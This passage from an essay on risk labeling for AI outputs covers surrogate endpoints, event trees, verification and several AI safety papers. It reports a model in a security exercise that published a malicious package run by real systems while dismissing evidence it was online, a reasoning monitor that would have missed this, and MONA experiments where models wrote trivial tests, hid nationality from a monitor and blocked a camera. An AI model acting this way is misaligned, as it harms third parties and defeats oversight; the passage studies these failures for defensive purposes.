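A 2026 incident shows both the value of such rules and how they can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional company's systems. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, including one at a security company unconnected to the exercise.

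Before anyone downloaded the package, a labeler could know that publishing harmful code where strangers can install it affects other people's systems, and that removing it later doesn't undo what it has already done. The labeler didn't need to predict which 15 systems would run the package, which nobody could have done.

The rule about other people's systems works only if the guard identifies those systems as real. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was a simulation. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' aims. It later blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, because the model had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

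Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incident. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed it, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the exercise was simulated and no real harm was occurring. A guard should therefore get facts from the network itself, such as whether a connection reaches the outside world, rather than from the agent it is checking.

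## When a label needs a prediction of consequences

A risk label is the probability of serious harm, H, given the output, x, and whatever else the labeler knows. A labeler who assigns these probabilities accurately is forecasting, even without thinking about the future. For example, a labeler who never imagines a cyberattack can still follow a rule that flags an agent for deleting the last copy of a file. But the rule is useful only because organizations sometimes need that copy later, and whoever wrote the rule was relying on this.

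A trained classifier also predicts consequences, even if nothing inside it resembles a simulation. Suppose it gives each of a thousand deletions a score of 2 percent. If the scores are accurate, about 20 of those deletions will lead to lost records. A yes-or-no label is a cruder prediction that the risk is above or below some threshold.

A developer therefore can't avoid prediction, but can choose whether to make it explicit and how far ahead to predict. Xiong and colleagues trained a guard, VANGUARD, and explicit forecasts made it more accurate. But it was much worse at recognizing harm many steps away than nearer harm, so a fact available today, if it is enough to decide the label, is a better basis than a long forecast.

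### When a fact available today is enough

Suppose the labeler can check some fact, s, such as whether the hospitals still have a copy of their records that they could restore. The rules of probability give

P(H | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(H | s, x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of s. A reliable check settles which value is the true one, and leaves the labeler with P(H | s, x). The check makes a forecast for the particular output unnecessary if

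P(H | s, x) = P(H | s).

Once the labeler knows s, the output provides no further information about later harm, so the labeler needs only one number for each value of s. If attacks destroy the live records of 2 percent of hospital groups each year, the yearly risk is 2 percent for any deletion that leaves no copy. The label still depends on a forecast, but the labeler can look it up as a rate.

This condition comes from medicine, where a trial that waits for patients to die can take many years. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked when researchers could compare treatments by an earlier measurement instead. Let λ be the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint, such as death, at time t. Let S(t) be the history of the surrogate up to then, and let x now stand for the treatment. Prentice's criterion is

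λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)).

Among patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate must be the same whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must also help predict death, since otherwise an irrelevant surrogate could meet the first condition. If both conditions hold, treatments that have the same effect on the surrogate also have the same effect on the death rate.

Prentice considers using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of screening programs. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, and narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

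A labeler who uses serious code flaws as a surrogate has the same difficulty. The surrogate works only if code without such a flaw is nearly always safe and code with one is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. A deceptive assistant that puts its flaws only in pump controls violates the second condition, because its flaws do more damage than an honest assistant's. Including exposure in the surrogate would partly fix this.

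A catastrophe classifier needs to meet only the first requirement. Every output the judged model might produce must carry only a tiny risk if it lacks the surrogate. If only the second requirement fails, the classifier still flags the dangerous outputs but ranks them badly.

Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. A new AI model is like a new treatment, so a surrogate that worked for one model's outputs may fail for the next model's, and developers would have to validate it again.

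### Combining several surrogates

One measurement rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction. Their method uses two datasets. One comes from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the surrogates but is too recent to include the long-term outcome, Y. The other is older and has the surrogates and the outcome but not the treatment. The surrogate index is

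μ(s, z) = E[Y | S = s, Z = z],

the average outcome in the older data for people with surrogate values s and background characteristics z. The researchers calculate the index for everyone in the experiment, and the treatment's average effect on the index is their estimate of its long-term effect.

Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' mathematics scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In older school records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. Researchers can then estimate the effect on graduation as 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points, years before any of the pupils could graduate.

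The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Nothing apart from the recorded background characteristics influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared, as random assignment would ensure.
- The surrogates satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- The surrogates predict the outcome equally well in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to predict them. Using employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, they came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. But they could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the full nine years of data. With just the two incomplete datasets, researchers can't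 test whether the surrogates satisfy Prentice's criterion. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies.

A developer could try this with code, using old security records to predict a flaw's damage from its type, how easily attackers can reach it and how many people use the software. The comparability assumption would be hard to defend, because a new model can make attackers far more capable, as Carlini and colleagues found with the Firefox flaws. The damage a given flaw did in the past may therefore be a poor guide to the damage it will do next year. Catastrophes are also too rare in the records to fit the index to them directly.

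Online platforms have more experience than almost anyone in checking whether short-term measures predict long-term outcomes, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about what users do months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change with a good short-term effect rarely has a bad long-term one. An analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix found that the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of cases.

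The exceptions are more worrying for labeling. Facebook switched off some of its rules against low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, people spent less time there at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. The experts listed changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are most common. Training a model to do well on a surrogate could produce similar reversals, because training rewards whatever improves the measurement soonest.

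Data without experiments can also mislead. Very active users tend to stay longer partly because they have more free time, so making someone more active may not make them stay longer. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, several standard methods for estimating long-term effects from ordinary usage data gave biased answers, some with the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the index for cases with such hidden factors. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, but a developer worried about catastrophes can't run one.

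### The heart-drug trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s, is the standard example of how surrogates can mislead. People who have had a heart attack often have extra, premature heartbeats. Fleming and DeMets (1996) explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from heart problems. Three drugs suppressed the extra beats, and US regulators approved them for patients with severe rhythm problems. More than 200,000 Americans a year were taking them before any trial had tested whether they saved lives.

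CAST tested this in heart-attack survivors. The researchers first gave each patient the drugs and kept only the patients who responded well. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the trial, defines a good response as at least 80 percent fewer premature beats and at least 90 percent fewer short runs of abnormally fast rhythm. Every patient in the main trial had therefore already met the standard for the surrogate.

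The researchers then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Rhythm problems caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo, and these were the deaths the drugs were supposed to prevent. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a 3.6-fold increase in the risk of such deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.9.

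The drugs improved the surrogate but killed patients. Premature beats predicted death in untreated people, but the drugs also affected survival in a way that the count of beats did not capture. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, suggest that the drugs may have slowed electrical signals in the heart enough for them to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm.

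Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail. Each has a counterpart in the labeling of AI outputs:

- The surrogate accompanies the harm without helping to cause it. Messy code may contain more flaws, but tidying the layout removes none of them.
- The harm has several causes, and the change affects only the one that the surrogate measures. An assistant trained until no memory errors remain can still derive reset codes from the clock.
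- The change works through a path that bypasses the surrogate. An agent can make a risky change by editing a file when the guard checks only commands.
- The change does harm through an unrelated side effect, as when an assistant repairs a flaw by adding a library that contains a backdoor.

They consider side effects the most important of the four, and trials of cholesterol treatments show why. Across 50 trials, the treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent. But deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, which left total deaths 1 percent higher. In a later trial, another drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and deaths by 30 percent. Doctors who used cholesterol as a surrogate for survival would therefore have been right about simvastatin but wrong about the earlier treatments.

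Premature beats would still have been a good reason to watch a patient more closely, but it was a mistake to treat their disappearance as proof of safety. Labelers can make the same mistake by treating a clean scan or a passed test as proof that an output is safe. The mistake is more likely when a developer trains a model until it passes these checks.

### Rejecting what nobody understands

If no surrogate is good enough, a developer can still try to avoid making a long forecast. The simplest way is to follow the conservative rule in ARC's default construction and flag any part of an action that the examiner does not understand.

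In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss a similar policy for the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI system protects a diamond. The system chooses plans by predicting what a camera will show afterwards. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of those might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. A developer who rejected every plan that people couldn't follow would avoid these tricks without having to know how they worked.

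Christiano and colleagues worry that plans nobody understands could be very effective, and that somebody would then probably deploy a system that used them despite the risk. The rule also misses delayed harm from actions that are easy to understand, such as deleting old backups. If the rule also required examiners to understand an action's consequences, they would again have to forecast them.

### Approving each step in advance

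In *MONA*, which appeared in January 2025, the forecast comes from an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of immediate and expected future rewards, so the agent can learn to take a step now because it will pay off later. The method in *MONA* trains the agent to maximize only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward for the step and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later rewards never count toward earlier steps. The agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick that needs several steps, unless the overseer approves of the preparation itself.

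The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small tasks. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests even if they were too easy. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program would pass, so its measured score rose while its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained on approval had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

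In the second task, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to avoid the monitor and still scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, this model's summary described the same finances more doubtfully. The approval-trained model scored about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

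The third task was a simulated grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each block it pushed into the hole, but the task ended when the camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The approval-trained agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but some planning distances still let it succeed without cheating.

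The method's best feature is that it worked in all three tasks without the overseer recognizing the trick. It could reduce the delayed harm that an agent learns to set up deliberately. But the experiments were small, the two with language models had only two steps, and the method doesn't stop a model from pursuing aims it learned elsewhere in its training.

The method also does little to prevent accidents. The hospital group's agent was not setting up a later step when it deleted the backups. The method relies on the overseer's forecast, and an overseer who thought old backups were useless would have approved the deletion. The method doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step either, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. *MONA* recommends making each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately, but the answer about drying powders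 is already a single step, and smaller steps would not reveal who is asking.

Requiring approval also reduces performance somewhat. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts found baffling at first and later considered brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. *MONA* presented the method as preparation for systems far more capable than people and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

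### Handing on the judgment year by year

Some harms develop so slowly that a person today might not recognize them even in a perfect forecast. Christiano and colleagues hope people will not need to recognize them. In what they call narrow elicitation, people ask an AI system only about plain facts, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. They argue that such answers may be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful system.

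Christiano would evaluate distant futures by delegation, starting from plain facts. People in 2026 would judge only whether people in 2027 were living normally, eating normal food and subject only to influences that the people of 2026 had chosen to accept. If so, they would trust the people of 2027 to judge 2028, and so on. He compares this to how people decide what to do tomorrow and let their future selves decide about the day after. AI systems could protect people in the meantime, so human judgment would not have to improve as fast as AI does.

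Even if each judge in a chain covers only a short period, the later ones will face a strange world. The judges of 2039 will have to decide which of the latest changes are manipulation. People constantly influence one another, often in competition, so ordinary persuasion is hard to separate from persuasion by AI. If the judges can't tell and ask their successors whether all is well, they are back to evaluating in hindsight. Slow changes are especially hard to catch, because officials could give up oversight of AI a little at a time without any one year looking alarming. If each yearly handover had a 2 percent chance of going wrong unnoticed, the chance of at least one failure in 20 years would be about 33 percent.

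Delegating the verdict to future judges also requires a long forecast. The judges of 2039 can't help label an output in 2026, so a world model would have to predict both their circumstances and their verdict. That effort makes sense for gradual changes in how people live and think, but it is unnecessary for lost hospital records, which anyone would recognize as harm.

### Testing the whole chain

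Some of what follows an output is the behavior of other software, and an evaluator can sometimes run that software instead of predicting what it will do. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators should examine how the components of an AI system affect one another.

In one hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service concludes that the employee is in crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file because of a moment of stress. An evaluator who tested only the language model would see a reasonable reply to a crisis, while one who tested only the finished chatbot might notice the report but not which component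 had caused it.

If an evaluator can safely run the real components, doing so gives better evidence than a forecast. A hospital group can try to restore its records on a spare machine after a deletion. In the driver example from *JANUS*, installing the update on a copy of the computer and starting the lighting software would reveal the problem in minutes, even if no model had learned that the two were incompatible.

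Neumann and Singh themselves describe the main obstacles. Each company usually sees only the components it manages. Components can interact in ways that testing them separately wouldn't reveal. AI agents increasingly choose their tools while they work, so part of the chain may not exist until the agent creates it. The paper proposes research directions but no tested method. Chains can also include people, such as an attacker or a stranger with three answers about powders, and an evaluator can't run them like software.

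### Which outputs need a world model

An explicit world model is worth building for outputs that pass the available checks but could still cause harm through events that a simulation can represent. The driver update is a good example when nobody can test it on a copy of the computer. For the deleted backups, checking for remaining copies and using a rough estimate of how often attacks happen gives a better label than simulating an attack. For the powder questions, the labeler lacks facts about the present, such as who is asking and what they already know. A world model that started from the wrong facts would give the wrong label even if it predicted events well.

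| Kind of output | Best surrogate | What the surrogate misses | When an explicit world model is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code with a subtle flaw | A serious flaw found by tools, review or a failed proof, whatever the exposure | Requirements nobody wrote down, and bugs that become exploitable only after later changes | When the danger depends on how the code will interact with systems that nobody can run as a test, or when the developer has to rank flaws by likely damage |
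| Hazardous knowledge in pieces | How much a linked set of answers lets someone do beyond what freely available sources allow | Pieces from unlinked accounts, other companies' models or textbooks, and experts who lack only one piece | Seldom for a single answer, where facts about the recipient matter more; sometimes for a linked set, to predict what a person could do with it |
| Agent actions with delayed effects | A change that nobody can undo, new permissions, a process left running, or an effect on other people's systems | Reversible changes that break a hidden dependency, and duties that fall due after the task ends | When an action passes these checks but alters something that other work depends on, and nobody can try it on a copy first |

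## Building a model that predicts consequences

An output that passes every available check may still need a forecast, as the driver update does when nobody can try it on a copy of the computer. The forecast requires building a world model that takes the output and returns a probability of serious harm. The easiest kind to build is a language model that writes out what might happen next. Nuclear safety analysts instead draw the possible sequences of events as a tree and give each branch a probability. Other researchers want a mathematical model precise enough for a computer to prove that an output is safe.

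### Asking a language model what happens next

Language models have learned from many news reports and histories, so they know something about which events tend to follow which. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, used this knowledge to predict what would happen if people acted on a model's advice. Their method builds a graph of events in six steps:

1. The graph starts from a user's request and the model's answer.
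2. A language model lists events that the answer could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on.
3. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and says whether the event would come within days, months or years.
4. The search stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if every event on the newest level has a low likelihood.
5. For the events that rank highest on likelihood and severity, a language model names the groups of people they would affect and describes those people's concerns.
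6. The model that gave the original answer reads all this and writes a new one.

Developers can also train a model on the rewritten answers, so that it gives similar answers without the search.

The computation required grows quickly with depth. If each event leads to five others, the sixth level alone has 15,625 events. Sun and colleagues suggest cutting off unlikely branches early, and their stopping rule already does some of this. Pruning is sensible for improving advice, but a catastrophe classifier has to detect events that are nearly always unlikely. In the case of the deleted backups, the language model might rate the likelihood of a cyberattack as "low". If it rated every other event on that level "low" too, the search would end before it reached the lost records.

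The ratings are also words instead of probabilities, so a labeler can't compare them with a threshold such as one in a million. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model the uncertainty in how one event leads to another.

### Better answers and true forecasts

To test the method, the researchers collected 100 requests written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics such as education, work and relationships. The requests contain nothing openly harmful, but acting on the answers could lead to harm. A language model then suggested long-term consequences for each request, and annotators judged whether the chain of reasoning led to a plausible harm. The labels therefore record whether harm seemed plausible to people who had just read a model's account of how it might happen, not whether any harm occurred.

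Sun and colleagues report that recognition of these requests improved by more than 20 percent. Because language models helped produce both the labels and the forecasts, some of that gain may reflect agreement between models.

The researchers also took 100 requests from each of three existing safety benchmarks and had GPT-4o choose between two answers to each request. The rewritten answers won 92, 76 and 54 percent of the comparisons on the three benchmarks against one rival method, in which several copies of a model debate the answer. The 54 percent was on the benchmark that hides harmful requests inside long stories.

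These results show that the forecasts led to answers the judge preferred, but not that the forecasts were true, because the judge was comparing answers rather than forecasts. A model that read an alarming but false forecast would probably also write a more careful answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model forecasts written for a different request and measuring how much of the gain remained. Many of the benchmark requests were openly harmful, and a model can refuse those without a forecast.

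The paper compares one forecast with real events. The researchers wrote a request from an engineer who wanted software that detects emissions tests and adjusts the engine during them, as Volkswagen's did. The first answer explained how to build it. The second answer, written after forecasts of an official investigation and a public outcry, advised against it. The researchers had left out names and dates so that the model would not recall the real case, but the scandal was famous and is easy to recognize from the description.

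About 72 percent of the errors they found in the forecasts were causal, meaning that one event would not lead to the next, and only 1 percent were factual. These figures don't measure how often the forecasts were wrong, but they suggest that the models were weakest at cause and effect, which a risk label depends on most.

Even a good forecast may not improve the output. One user asked how long to make his cousin wait in the car while he robbed a convenience store. The forecast reasonably identified the people the robbery would affect. The rewritten answer urged him to reconsider, then recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

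### Forecasting the next screen and the whole task

Before an agent acts, the language model in *SafePred* uses the current state to predict what the action will change on the screen and how it will affect the rest of the task, including any irreversible damage. The method avoids long chains of imagined events, which the paper describes as unreliable. The model then compares both predictions with a list of written policies. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

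In the paper's example, which resembles the driver update, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python, a programming language, and breaks other software that needs the old version. The owner may then have to reinstall the whole system.

The researchers tested the guard on an agent that used GPT-4o. On 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the agent followed the policies in 99 percent of tasks with the guard and 87 percent without it. It also completed more tasks with the guard, 35 percent compared with 22 percent without it. On WASP, where web pages contain malicious instructions, the guard raised compliance from 55 to 98 percent.

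The evidence on delayed harm is much thinner. In 44 of the OS-Harm tasks, the risk was long-term, such as a password stored where others could later read it. The agent complied in 93.2 percent of these without the guard and 100 percent with it, a difference of three tasks. A general instruction to be safe also achieved 100 percent, but the agent then finished only one of the 44 tasks. The reported completion rate with the guard, 35 percent, is probably a mistake, because it repeats the figure for all 100 tasks and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35 percent.

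When the researchers removed the long-term prediction, compliance on these tasks fell back to 93 percent. The prediction may therefore have helped, but three tasks are too few to be sure. A language model judged whether the agent had complied, and no task ran long enough for delayed harm to happen. The paper acknowledges that existing benchmarks do not represent delayed or cumulative harm.

Forecasting also did little to improve the labels themselves. When the researchers tested how well several guards labeled individual steps in WASP as safe or unsafe, *SafePred* was right 90.6 percent of the time and the best reactive guard 89.5 percent. Another reactive guard had the lowest false-alarm rate, 2.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for *SafePred*. With the forecasts, the agent took about three times as long to run and processed nearly twice as much text.

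### How many rollouts a rare event needs

Neither of these methods gives the probability of harm. The direct way to get one is to run a simulation many times and count how often it ends badly. If harm follows in a fraction p of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in N rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a path of probability p at least once, the labeler needs about 3/p rollouts. If the path to catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, the labeler needs about three million.

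Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million harm with a typical error of 20 percent takes about 25 occurrences, which means about 25 million rollouts. At one cent per rollout, a single label would cost $250,000. The limit worked out earlier for a product that gives a billion outputs is even stricter, at one in 100 billion per output. Checking one output against that limit would take about 300 billion rollouts.

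The developer wanted a classifier partly because catastrophic outputs are too rare to find by testing. Labeling an output raises the same problem, because catastrophes are also rare among its possible consequences. The problem is worse in labeling because the developer has to solve it for every output.

Estimating each part of a path separately can avoid most of the rollouts, as in ARC's example of three conditions that must all hold. Suppose the path consists of three events in order, each with a 1 in 100 chance once the earlier ones have happened. A labeler who restarts the simulation after each event would need about 300 rollouts per stage, or 900 in total instead of three million. But the labeler has to know in advance which three events to look for.

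### Drawing the tree

An event tree lists such events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as a map of the possible outcomes of a single starting event. A fault tree traces an accident back to its causes.

For the deleted backups, one path through the tree might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Event | Probability, given the events above it |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers enter the hospitals' network within a year | 5% |
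| They scramble the live records | 40% |
| Nobody has made new backups by then | 50% |
| Nobody can rebuild the records from other sources | 80% |

The probability of the whole path is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8 percent. A full tree would include other ways of losing the records, such as a fire in the server room, and the risk label would be the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful paths.

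Nuclear engineers developed this approach for reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) names the US Reactor Safety Study as the landmark work, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the modern version, which has three levels. Analysts estimate how often the reactor core will be damaged, then how likely the containment is to fail and release radioactive material, and then how the release would affect people and the environment. They base these estimates on past records, component tests and expert judgment.

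The nuclear industry uses probabilities, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also requires it to analyze a limited set of accidents without estimating how likely they are, to ensure a baseline of resilience. The irreversibility rule for agents likewise needs no estimate of how likely an attack is.

Researchers have begun to build similar models for AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) models criminal attacks on a large company using six quantities. The first two are the number of criminal groups and the number of attacks each group attempts in a year. The next three are the probabilities of success at successive stages of an attack, each given success at the earlier stages. The last is the damage from a successful attack.

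Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, and each attack must pass three stages, with chances of 40, 25 and 10 percent. One attack in a hundred then succeeds, for ten successes a year. If an AI system doubled the chance at each stage, there would be 80 successes a year, but a labeler who looked at any one stage would see only a doubling. The study estimates the chance of success at only one stage.

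*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from an AI system's abilities to the final harm for six kinds of catastrophe, including biological weapons and gradual loss of control. It does not assign probabilities to those steps.

Drawing an event tree mainly takes expert time, so people can't draw one for each of a billion outputs. But a single tree could cover every deletion that leaves no copy, with a few numbers changed for each organization. A language model could draw trees for less common outputs, but the trees would include its mistakes about cause and effect.

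### Small disagreements multiply

Suppose harm requires ten events in a row. If each has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before, the probability of all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If each has a probability of 0.8, the result is about 0.11. Two experts with this small disagreement about every event would give labels that differed by a factor of about three.

The problem gets worse when the links are unlikely, as they often are on the way to a catastrophe. A path of ten links has a probability of about one in 10 million if each link has a 20 percent chance, and one in 10 billion if each has a 10 percent chance. Few people can reliably distinguish a 10 percent chance from a 20 percent chance of something that has never happened, but the difference changes the label about a thousandfold.

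The same arithmetic applies to the accuracy of a forecast. If a world model predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time, it has about a 35 percent chance of getting ten steps in a row right. The label may still be correct, because many mistakes don't affect it. For example, a forecast that was wrong about which day the attackers entered the hospitals' network would still end with the records lost.

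Adding detail can also make a path look safer than it is. Suppose an analyst splits an event with a probability of 0.8 into three smaller ones. Each should get about 0.93, but if the analyst gives each 0.8 out of habit, the combined probability falls to 0.51.

Treating events with a shared cause as independent can produce a larger error. If a hospital group keeps two backups that each fail in 1 percent of years, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one year out of 10,000. If a single stolen password lets an attacker delete both, the true figure could be as high as one in 100. Analysts can represent a shared cause in a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which events affect which others, but only if they know about it.

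### Paths that nobody listed

Leaving out a path to harm can only make a label too low, whereas a wrong probability can cause an error in either direction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives missing paths as the main reason that the nuclear method fits AI poorly without significant changes. The method assumes that analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. A reactor has well-understood parts and a known range of operating conditions, but a language model takes requests about nearly anything and can fail in ways that hide the error.

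*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to make the search for hazards more systematic. Assessors consider the system's capabilities, the subjects it knows about, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of the world it could affect. This should turn up hazards that a list of familiar worries would miss, but it can't show that assessors have found every hazard.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list all the possible AI catastrophes in advance. They divide such events into those that have happened, those someone has imagined and those nobody has imagined. Probabilities apply only to the first two groups. People tend to expect the future to resemble the past, so they neglect anything worse than they have already seen.

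Carpenter and colleagues' remedy is to have one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance experts estimate the probability and losses, and to keep repeating the process. They take the idea from a US government program in which insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. One scenario specifies a car bomb containing radioactive cesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, and even gives the wind speed. Each new scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, though Carpenter and colleagues don't claim that this would ever empty the unimagined group.

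Some disasters don't follow a path. Chin distinguishes chains of events from failures in tightly connected systems, where several small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. For example, a minor disruption to a highly efficient supply chain could spread and come back to worsen the original problem. An event tree can't easily represent such a loop.

### Proving that an output is safe

A proof about a program covers what the program does with its inputs. To prove something about the consequences, a developer also needs a mathematical description of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with three additional parts:

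- **The world model** describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In one of their examples, an AI system screens DNA sequences before anyone makes them. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison, and to accept those that could benefit health. The system has to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a cautious limit.

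The paper ranks possible world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. A level 2 model generates explicit causal models, and people can test it by checking whether it assigns enough probability to published scientific models. Level 3 requires experts to check the causal models in full, and level 4 requires a proof that they are consistent with the laws of physics. At level 5 the developer needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

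The predictive guards of 2026 are at level 1. *SafePred* and VANGUARD, the guard from *JANUS*, both use language models to predict consequences. They made such predictions more useful in practice, but neither came with a proof or a limit on its probability of failure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* agrees that provable assurances about advanced AI would be the most dependable, though its method relies on assessors working through possible hazards.

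Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead listing everything a person might do and requiring the verifier to check every case. A hospital group could use this approach for its backups. The world model would allow attackers to do anything to the live records, and the specification would require that the hospitals can always restore them. An output that deletes the last backup copy would immediately fail this specification. The verifier would need a model of the storage system, but not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

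How restrictive this caution is depends on which events the model includes as possible. If it includes attackers who can also destroy every backup, no deletion policy passes. The developer has to choose which events to include, and a proof can't show whether that choice is right.

### A limit from the most worrying plausible theory

A labeler usually has several theories about how the world works and doesn't know which is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* how to put an upper limit on the probability of harm in this situation. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people when one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote could ignore that member. The most pessimistic member's estimate of the probability of harm is never below that member's, but it may be far too high. They therefore also consider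 how plausible each theory is.

Suppose the data leave four theories about what happens after some action:

| Theory | Plausibility given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by plausibility, is 3.8 percent. If theory C is true, that is far too low.

The paper's first rule multiplies the two numbers in each row and uses the theory with the largest product. Here that theory is D, so the limit is 90 percent. The researchers prove that with enough data this limit is at least as high as the true chance of harm. This is because the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible, and any other theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

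This proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. An agent's own actions change what it sees next, so the researchers also give a rule that doesn't need this assumption. The labeler ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a share α of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. With α at 5 percent, the labeler keeps A, B and C, and the limit is 20 percent. With α at 1 percent, it also keeps D, and the limit is 90 percent.

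To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the limit is never too low, the labeler must choose

α < δ × P(τ*),

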